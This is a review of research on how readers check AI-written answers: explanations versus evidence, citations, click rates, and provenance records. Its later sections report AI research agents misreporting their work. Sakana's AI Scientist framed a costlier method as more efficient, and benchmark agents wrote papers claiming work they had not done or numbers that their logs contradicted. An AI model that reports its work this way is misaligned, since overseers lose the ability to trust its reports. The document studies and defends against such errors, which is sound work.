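The effect of the evidence also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as the place where a study took place, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species or a summary of the main finding, readers were significantly more accurate with the document than with the explanation. They were also less accurate with passages than with the document, though that difference could be chance, and readers given passages tended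 to reject answers they could not fully confirm. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because three paragraphs can be enough to show where a study took place but may well leave out one of five threats in a list.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the results. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the prompt told the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for errors might have helped more. Some of the false answers were also fairly crude. One put a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which a reader could catch from any relevant paragraph. Readers might do worse than 81% on subtler errors, such as a figure that the AI took from the wrong year.

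### When the explanation is wrong

The same pattern appeared with earlier models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims and had intended them to be deceptive. Participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with ten retrieved paragraphs and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minutes with the explanation.

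Again the averages concealed most of what happened:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The paragraphs avoided that harm but did little to help people catch the errors, because people who read them were right 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Part of the reason is that the ten paragraphs the search found contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

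Showing people both the paragraphs and the explanation gave disappointing results. They were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong, even though they took 2.7 minutes per claim and so evidently did read. Each group had only 16 people, and ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of the claims, so each of these figures rests on about 70 judgements. The 11-point gap between paragraphs alone and paragraphs with an explanation is therefore suggestive at best.

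Showing people arguments for both sides made them rely less on wrong explanations, but their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right. Those were about 78% of the claims, and the loss on them outweighed the gain on the rest. A model can usually write a persuasive argument for the false side, but sometimes it failed to, and people used that as a clue.

A newer experiment is a little more favourable to two-sided explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people AI answers to hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but could not normally solve such problems. The results imply that people caught about 47% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 42% with an explanation arguing for the answer, and 53% with arguments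 on both sides. Each group had 25 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations increase misplaced trust, but their main measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was slightly lower with a one-sided explanation (43.9%) than with none (47.3%).

Explanations clearly help on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw only that answer found the right one 27.5% of the time. The rate was 47.5% with an AI explanation and 36.2% with an explanation by a human expert. Overall accuracy with AI explanations was 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%. On visual puzzles, people shown AI explanations corrected the AI's errors least often (16.2%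 of the time), though the differences between displays were not significant.

A likely reason for the good result is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of the explanation and find errors. The people given explanations in the CSIRO experiment had no article to check them against. This suggests that an explanation of how the ministry's forecast follows from three stated assumptions could help the analyst if she can see the assumptions. An assurance that a report she cannot see supports the forecast would be much less useful.

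### Fetching evidence and recommending a verdict

Source passages and explanations of an answer differ in length, style and authorship, so it is hard to tell from these experiments which difference matters. Irons and colleagues favour an account from earlier research on automation, in which people usually perform better when a machine gathers information, but disengage, know less about the situation and become worse at noticing mistakes when it also makes the decision. On this account, the important difference is that the passages left the decision to the reader, while the explanations recommended one.

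The best test of which evidence helps readers catch errors is *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an assistant that checks a sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting exact quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of people each saw a different selection of these parts, and a tenth worked unaided. They checked real output from Google's Gemini models, and the analysis centred on 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged 60% of these sentences correctly, compared with 69% for unaided people.

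Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, clearly improved on unaided accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people with this version scored 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% unaided, so the quotations did not lower accuracy even then. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the assistant was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where the assistant was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

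A verdict alone did not significantly hurt people on the sentences the assistant got wrong, but a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score did, perhaps because the additions made it look better founded. Search results without selected quotations made no difference. A tool that fetches evidence therefore has to find the relevant lines, not just pages that might contain them.

The benefit also faded when the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer gave a significant improvement, and the version that showed everything made people less accurate. This is evidence against the thesis that tools are the bottleneck, since practice helped these checkers more than the best tool had. Skilled checkers might still benefit from quotations on harder material, or work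 faster with them.

The quotations did improve the final result when used selectively. The assistant alone was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when groups of unaided people judged the low-confidence sentences, and to 91.3% when those people had quotations.

Easy access to evidence may also limit the harm that explanations do. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdict on a claim and decided whether to use it or do more research. They could open two evidence documents in the same window. People followed wrong verdicts 32% of the time when an explanation described the AI's uncertainty, 39% when it defended the verdict and 36% when there was no explanation. These differences were not significant, but explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence from 83% to 55–57%.

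This result offers limited reassurance because every group saw the AI's verdict. The experiment compared a verdict with and without an explanation, so it could not show how people would have done with evidence alone. Participants could also choose to "do more research", a cautious option that a busy analyst may not have. Earlier experiments do support the broader point about evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones.

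The method used to choose passages can favour the claim being checked. The CSIRO experiment used the AI's own answer as the search query, so the search was for passages that resembled the answer. This works well when a false answer contains words that appear nowhere in the source, but less well when the source discusses the same subject at length and contradicts the claim in a footnote.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar working tool built by the same agency. The tool extracts data from scientific papers and, for each value, shows the three best-matching paragraphs with the shared words in bold, along with a signal of how closely the value matches the text. It shows an AI explanation only if the user asks for one. In case studies, the researchers counted how many values scientists corrected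 and how long they took. Those numbers can't show how many errors the scientists missed.

### The smallest excerpt that reproduces an answer

If selected quotations help, the next problem is knowing whether a tool has selected enough of them. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose an automated test. A model answers a question about a document, then the same model answers it again using only an excerpt. If the two answers are equivalent, the excerpt counts as "verifiable provenance". The excerpt is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

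Let *T* be the full text, *Q* the question and *L* the model. An excerpt *P* passes if the model's answer *L*(*P*, *Q*) means the same as *L*(*T*, *Q*). It is minimal if it passes but would fail with any one sentence removed. A document can have several minimal excerpts, for instance when it states the same fact in two places.

The motivating case is a database of police use of force in California, for which journalists want the names of the officers involved in more than 3,500 cases. One file is 35 pages long, and reporters often read whole files to check a name. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that cut reviewing time to one-seventh, but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

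Models are unreliable at pointing to their own evidence. Lin and colleagues say that roughly half of the excerpts models selected failed the test, although their averages over five sets of documents are somewhat better. Failure rates were 26% for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are now old. Searching for the sentences most similar to the question did no better. Even when these excerpts included a tenth of the document, they reproduced the answer only 49–78% of the time. A reader who gets an insufficient excerpt still has to go back to the full document.

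Their own method divides the document into blocks, ranks them by relevance, and looks for a small set of top-ranked blocks from which the model gives its original answer. It then deletes sentences from that set, keeping a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so the final excerpt always produces the original answer. Starting from the whole document and deleting one sentence at a time would also work, but on scientific papers that took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. The block-based method is faster and costs about as much as asking the question again.

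An excerpt can pass the test even when the answer is false, because the test only checks whether the excerpt is enough for the model to give that answer. Suppose the rail report's source says that ridership "fell to 8% below its 2015 level" after the 2019 fare rise, and the model reads this as a fall of 8% caused by the fare rise. Given that sentence alone, the model will probably make the same mistake again, and the excerpt will pass. Lin and colleagues say that no excerpt can be correct support for a wrong answer.

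Minimal excerpts create a further problem because they leave out every sentence that isn't needed to reproduce the model's answer. If page 3 gives a passenger count and page 30 corrects it, a model that overlooked the correction will reproduce its answer from page 3 alone, so the excerpt will omit page 30. Averages and other calculations have a similar problem. In the paper's example, the model can reproduce the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, which is 3, from an excerpt that contains only the number 3.

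A model may know an answer from its training, as with Germany's capital in the previous section, so the test can show which sentences would have been enough, but not which ones the model originally used.

The excerpt can still help a reader. In the ridership example, she would see the exact sentence the model misread and have a good chance of noticing the error, so the method is a promising way to fetch evidence. It would become harmful if a product showed the test result as a green tick marked "verified", since many readers would take that to mean the claim is true.

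### Scores and colours beside the text

Several designs reduce the evidence to a signal of this kind. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a panel that displays "Provenance Density", or how much evidence supports the claims in a text. For a well-supported text, the panel might show that five out of five claims have support, with a short list of sources. In the experiment, 81 people each read three short texts, one with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the panel. Some texts were true and others were fluent but made up, including one about a Chinese dynasty that never existed. People rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

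| Display | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Provenance Density panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

Without a label, people could not tell true texts from false ones. The panel made a very large difference, but it was never wrong, because the researchers gave every true text a full score and every false text an empty one. The experiment therefore shows that people will believe a display that contains the correct answer, but not how they would fare with one that makes mistakes. The researchers themselves treat the result as an upper limit. A smaller flaw is that the only false text anyone saw with the panel was about matcha tea.

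The researchers also ran their actual software on 200 AI answers, of which 41 were false. They measured how often a score ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 47% for the amount of evidence alone and 53.5% for the full score, which also falls when the model contradicts itself over five attempts at the same question. The contradiction check alone scored 60%. Part of the problem is that many web pages repeat popular misconceptions, and the software counts those pages as support.

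In the paper, people give a lot of weight to the panel, but the software behind it can barely distinguish true answers from false ones. Readers treat the panel as a verdict, even though it appears to report evidence. A reader who trusted the real version as much as the participants trusted the ideal one would often become more confident in a false answer.

A signal is safer when it covers something software can determine, such as whether a quotation appears in its source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, underlined AI-supplied quotations in green, yellow or red according to how closely the wording matched the source document. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the matching passage. Twenty-six creative professionals edited scripts about climate change with this version and with one that had only numbered citations.

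The researchers checked the 84 of 1,340 quotations that were marked yellow or red and found that 79 were faulty. The model had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers did not check the green quotations in the same way, so the share of faulty quotations that were marked green is unknown.

People also noticed the colours. They moved the cursor over citations and underlines an average of 21.4 times, against 3.5 with the plain version, and returned more often to the doubtful quotations than to the green ones. Some of the increase may be because underlined sentences cover more of the screen than small citation numbers do. Opening the sources is better evidence of checking, but the rise from 1.8 to 2.6 documents per person could be chance. Trust in the system rose significantly, from 4.6 to 5.1 on a 7-point scale.

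The study did not measure whether people caught more errors, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. It may have been for made-up quotations, since a red line marks the problem directly and leaves the reader little to judge. But a green line means only that the words are in the document, so an exact quotation from an outdated report would still have been green. One participant complained that the system's material on hydrogen was misleading and factually wrong, and another that its sources were out of date.

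## Whether readers follow the links

Most of the experiments in the previous section asked people to judge claims, which readers outside a laboratory are rarely asked to do. The formula in the first section used an assumed figure of 30% for the share of a report's wrong claims that a reader checks. This share has more room to grow than the others in the formula, so the value of links depends heavily on how often people use them unprompted.

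### Trust in answers that carry citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. For some people, the citations referred to web pages found by searching for the answer's text, and for others, to random pages from earlier participants' questions. Moving the cursor over a number showed the page's address.

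Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

The paper reports that trust rose even when the citations were random. In its regression, the estimated gain was 0.39 points for relevant citations and 0.27 points less for random ones, which leaves only 0.13 points that could easily be chance. But relevant and random citations looked identical until someone moved the cursor over them, and people did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For this checking to explain the 0.27-point gap, ratings of the checked answers would have had to drop by almost 3 points, yet answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. The gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two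 groups. Most participants saw only a citation number beside the answer, and it seems to have raised their trust a little whether the citation was relevant or random.

People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This correlation can't show that checking lowers trust, because readers have more reason to check an answer they already doubt, and a visibly poor answer could cause both the check and the low rating. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt leads to checking. Consistent with this, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers significantly less. This is also discouraging, because an irrelevant source should have been a warning. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

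Interviews suggest how a link can raise trust even when the reader doesn't open it. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes research at Northwestern University in which 20 people talked about using AI for news. Some scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without opening them, and reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI's answer. But the audits of citations showed that a real source often does not support the sentence that cites it.

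### How often people click

The largest study of citation use concerns Wikipedia, where human editors supply the links. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses cited in articles, 93% got no clicks during those four weeks.

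Readers also clicked on references less often in better articles. Among articles matched on topic and popularity, the click rate was 0.68% for short ones and 0.27% for long ones. When an article grew substantially between October 2018 and April 2019, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly follow references when the article lacks the information they want. If so, even the 0.29% rate overstates how often readers check a claim.

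Click rates are similarly low for AI answers in ordinary search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. It also reran the searches in April, so some people may have seen different links.

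Searches that produce summaries also tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, which could explain part of the difference in ordinary clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same data and found that the difference remained after they controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits. Agarwal (2026) provides firmer evidence of cause from a randomized experiment, which used a browser extension to remove the summaries for some people. Summaries cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%.

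Readers followed links much more often on a newspaper's own site. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's archive in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the normal results. These readers opened a cited article straight after about 14% of searches, while clicks on normal results fell by 21 percentage points.

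The gap between 1% and 14% probably reflects what people came for more than how easy the links were to use. People searching a newspaper's archive often want an article to read, while many people searching Google want a quick fact. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours, for example, has little to verify. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click because they want detail or want to verify something, and may not click because they are satisfied or have lost interest. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a person responsible for an AI report would check it, though they do show that adding links does not by itself make readers check sources.

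### Checking with a search button beside the answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to measuring actual checking. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. People could click a button beside each answer to search Google for the question, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

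Most people either always checked or never did. For each of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 did so for none and 54 for only some, although 115 said afterwards that they checked selectively. People were no more likely to visit these pages when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit them, and did worse than others on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the experience may have affected it. The effort of finding a source probably doesn't explain the pattern, since everyone could reach the search with one click.

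The checkers rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. They preferred to run a new search. This habit makes some sense, because a chatbot that gets the evidence wrong may also cite misleading sources, but it meant the citations were of almost no use to these readers.

Visiting more web pages did not predict better answers either. The researchers had picked questions on which websites conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first non-primates shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The same claim appears on many websites, but researchers had shown this in dolphins five years earlier. A reader who stopped at the first page with the chatbot's answer would have wrongly confirmed it. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall,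 but they did no better on the questions where they consulted them more, so the overall difference may reflect the kind of person who uses these tools.

The sample may not represent ordinary users, since most people left the study when asked to install the extension. The stakes were also low, at most £0.10 per question.

The stakes are higher for academics, who have professional reasons to get sources right. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers, most of them doctoral students, use AI tools for 30 minutes on tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud and did not know the study was about verification.

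Participants checked selectively. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, which may never happen, according to the study. Six reported inaccuracies but accepted them without checking further. One noticed that the tool had named the wrong version of a model and let it pass because it "amounts to the same thing", but she did check where a dataset came from because that was central to her work. Another confirmed one quotation but didn't check the next two. There were too few participants to estimate how often readers check, and observers mostly couldn't see quick decisions not to.

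### Too much effort, or no reason to check

Better tools should help if readers skip links because following them takes too long, but faster links will change little if readers see no reason to check.

The academics provide the clearest evidence that effort matters. Some links led to the wrong page or an outdated one, and one participant searched for a reference that the tool had invented. Others opened a paper with a promising title that turned out to be unrelated to their question. Some searched a source for the tool's wording and found nothing, because the tool had paraphrased the source. These people wanted to check, and a link to the right passage would have saved them work. The number of sources adds to the effort. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), four AI search engines averaged about 7 to 15 sources per answer. Opening them all, at one minute each, would take far longer than reading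 the answer.

Checks can remain uncommon even when they take almost no effort. On Wikipedia, desktop readers can see a reference by resting the cursor on its number for a second. They did this in 1.4% of page views, compared with 0.56% for clicks. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, seeing an address took equally little effort, and people did it for about 10% of answers.

Both explanations fit into one comparison. A check is worth a reader's time if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

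expected benefit = (chance that the claim is wrong) × (chance that she recognizes the error) × (what the error would cost her)

Suppose the analyst in the transport ministry thinks that 5% of claims are wrong, expects to recognize 80% of errors when she checks, and would lose an hour to each one that got through. She would then expect a check to save her 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes. By the first section's figures, a check takes 4 minutes without good links and 1 minute and 10 seconds with them, so she would check only if the links were good. If she thinks that only 1% of claims are wrong, she would expect a check to save about 29 seconds and would skip it even with good links.

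Better links therefore change the behaviour of people who are close to the threshold for checking. Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that few ordinary users may be, since nearly three quarters either always looked at other websites or never did. More of the academics seem to be close to it. None of these studies varied the effort of checking and the consequences of an error separately, so it is uncertain how much each matters, but the lack of a reason to check looks like the bigger obstacle for casual readers, while effort probably matters more for people who have to answer for the result.

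Readers can also misjudge the error rate, and citations may make this worse. If a row of citation numbers leads the analyst to believe that 1% of claims are wrong when the true figure is 5%, she will see less reason to follow the links. Showing her the system's measured error rate on similar reports might do more to get her to check than faster links would, though none of these studies tested that.

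### When a few careful readers can protect the rest

Low click rates matter less if a few people check on behalf of everyone, and Wikipedia depends on this. Piccardi and colleagues excluded editors from their data, so the 0.29% figure leaves out the people who do most to maintain the articles. A reader who never opens a reference can still benefit when an editor opens it and corrects the text.

An error in a widely read text may well be caught even if few readers check it. Suppose 1% of readers check a particular wrong claim, and 80% of them recognize the error if the link is good. Each reader then has a 0.8% chance of catching it, and the chance that at least one of *N* readers does so is 1 − 0.992^*N*, which is 55% for 100 readers and over 99.9% for 1,000. If 85% of links are good, these figures fall to 47% and 85%, because a link that is bad for one reader is bad for all of them. The calculation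 assumes that readers act independently, which is optimistic because a subtle error may fool most of them in the same way.

Readers who notice an error must also report it to someone who can correct the text. If only one in ten reports it, the chances fall from 47% to 7% for 100 readers and from 85% to 47% for 1,000. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but people do keep errors to themselves. The six academics who accepted inaccuracies had little reason to tell anyone, because the mistakes did not affect their own work. A correction also comes too late for people who have already read and used the claim, unless someone notifies them.

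The other condition is that many people read the same text. A Wikipedia article meets it, but an AI answer often has one reader. Even two people who type the same search may see different answers, because Google's AI summary for a given search may change over time, according to Pew Research Center. If the analyst corrects an error in her copy of the rail report, a colleague who asks the same system for a similar report next week may get the same error. A ministry could keep its AI reports in a shared archive, with corrections attached, so later readers benefit from earlier checks. Reporting errors to the developer could help more people if it led the developer to fix a recurring cause, such as a search system that keeps choosing an outdated page.

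## Provenance records: tracing a reported result to the work that produced it

The links discussed so far lead to documents that someone else wrote, but many numbers in AI-written reports were calculated by the system itself. If an AI agent built and ran the model behind the passenger forecast in the rail report, a citation can take the analyst to the survey data the agent started from, but she also needs a record of how the agent got from that data to the forecast. *Paper Pilot* (2026) makes this distinction for scientific manuscripts: a citation can support a statement about earlier work, but a newly reported measurement needs a link to the data and analysis that produced it.

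### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general model for provenance records. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the model's three basic parts. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a dataset, a program or a chart. An activity is something that happened and used or produced entities, such as running a program. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

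A PROV record links these parts with a small set of relations. An invented record for the passenger forecast might look like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| "6.2 million passengers" on page 12 | was derived from | results file |
| results file | was generated by | run 7 |
| run 7 | used | 2024 passenger survey |
| run 7 | used | version 3 of the forecasting program |
| run 7 | was associated with | the AI agent |
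| the AI agent | acted on behalf of | a consultancy |

Together, the links form a provenance graph. They point backwards in time, so the analyst can follow them from the number to the survey. If the survey turns out to have counted one station twice, she can also follow the links in reverse to find which numbers in the report depend on the survey.

In W3C's example, a blogger called Betty thinks that a newspaper's chart of crime figures contains an error. She learns from the record that Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc., grouped a government dataset by region and then drew the chart. Betty now has two steps to examine and a person to ask, but she still has to find the error herself.

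The relation "was derived from" means that the forecast came at least partly from the results file, but not that the file supports it. Suppose the file also contains the result of run 9, which assumed lower fares, and the agent copied that number by mistake. The first row of the table would still be true, and the analyst would have no warning.

### What claim-level auditability adds

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose records of how each piece of evidence bears on a claim. One of their motivating cases is The AI Scientist, a system by the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It was asked to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and its paper presented this as improved training efficiency. Although the logs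 showed what the system had run, independent evaluators spent hours working out that the claim no longer matched the goal.

Under the proposal, a research agent is auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. Reviewers may use the output, the provenance graph and the cited sources. If they have to repeat experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, the agent is not auditable.

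The graph contains sources (each with the relevant excerpt), reasoning steps and claims. Every link has a type: one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. A supporting link also has a strength from 0 to 1. Rasheed and colleagues want the system to check these links while it writes, and to keep claims that fail out of the final report. They propose four measures:

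- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim more strongly than some threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources.

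They illustrate the first three with a question about whether searching for documents makes a model's long answers more accurate. An ordinary system uses four sources to produce three claims. Only one claim has a valid path to a source (coverage 0.33), only one of the four citations is strong enough (soundness 0.25), and the answer mentions neither of the two contradictions in the evidence (transparency 0). With an explicit graph, all three scores are 1. The example explains what the measures mean but doesn't test whether real systems would reach those scores.

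Audit effort is the most useful addition, because a record can score perfectly on the other measures and still take all day to read. It is also the one measure for which the proposal has no data. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but one difficult step can take an expert longer than ten easy ones. The other measures have problems too. Soundness depends on an automated judge of whether the evidence supports a claim, and such judges make the errors described in the section on citations. Contradiction transparency requires someone to know how many conflicts there were to disclose.

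Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, apply a similar idea to experiments. Each claim becomes a separate record that includes the result of any check and a link to the exact row and value the claim relies on. If a paper reports an improvement of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment log shows a smaller one, a checker marks the claim as unsupported and stores both values. A reviewer can then retrieve all unsupported claims in the final draft without reading through thousands of logged events. This design was also only a proposal, but a later study built a working check of this kind and tried it on real agents' files.

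### How agent-written papers fail

The files come from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times.

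Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 some reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper reported work the agent had not done. The agents had instructions on which records to keep, including a plan timestamped before the experiments, yet 128 submissions had inadequate files or records.

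*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the judge's 540 gradings and found little sign that the agents had made up their results. Checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1% of the time, compared with 52% for checks of whether the paper matched the code and 38% for checks of whether numbers were traceable. Typical failures were a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

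They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors and not results. The other 211 fell into three groups:

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears, but only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |

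Misattribution therefore accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported claims, or 89%. The sample deliberately included extra claims that were likely to be traceable, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. In one case, a paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the method that the proposal was meant to improve on. In another, a paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. The six missing values may not have been invented either, since an agent may have calculated a number while writing and never saved it.

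The labels are reasonably reliable. Both annotators were members of the research team, but they didn't see the automated checker's verdicts. After the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 45 of the 48 claims that both had labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so misattribution may be slightly more common than the main figures suggest.

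This is some of the best evidence that provenance is a bottleneck. A reader of these papers would have had no practical way to notice that 0.9992 belonged to the other method, but a link to the exact file and line would have shown it immediately.

### Why searching for the number does not work

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching the agent's files for the reported value, the obvious automated check, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. A misattributed number passes this check because it is, by definition, in the files.

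A reported value can also match a number in a large result file by coincidence. There are 1,000 three-decimal values between 0 and 1. If a folder holds 2,000 such numbers drawn uniformly at random, the chance that it contains any particular value is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. When the researchers slightly altered reported values so that they were certainly wrong, about 88% still matched a number in the files.

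Their own checker looks at what each number describes as well as its value. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It reads the paper and picks out numbers with a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the words around each number or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It lists the numbers in the result files with their labels, such as a column heading or the text of a log line. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
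3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It skips matches in large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around the claim match each entry's label.
5. It repeats the search and scoring for ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report.

If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words attached to the entry, the score is:

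score = (number of words in both) ÷ √((number of words in either) × (number of words in *C*))

Suppose the words around the rail forecast are "forecast", "passengers", "new" and "line", and an entry's label contains "results", "forecast", "passengers" and "mean". They share two of the six distinct words, and the claim has four words, so the score is 2 ÷ √(6 × 4), or 0.41. An entry recording how long the program took would probably score 0.

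The decoys guard against a chance match. For a reported value of 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If the file is a dense grid of similar results with similar labels, some decoy will probably score as well as the reported value, and the match is then weak evidence. The checker certifies a claim only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, which had a label containing the words "half chain entropy bits" and scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the claim. In another paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, so a simple search would have accepted it, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11. The checker did not certify the claim, and the annotators independently labelled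 it "wrong source".

The two tests catch different errors. On the labelled claims, nearly all of the checker's performance came from the word score, and adding the decoys did not improve precision. But with the word score alone, the checker would have certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%, a reduction that would matter much more if an agent invented numbers.

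### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The annotators found that 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified (92%) were traceable. The researchers had fixed the rules before labelling anything, and on submissions held out for a final test, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. The trade-off for this precision is that the checker certifies only about 23% of claims.

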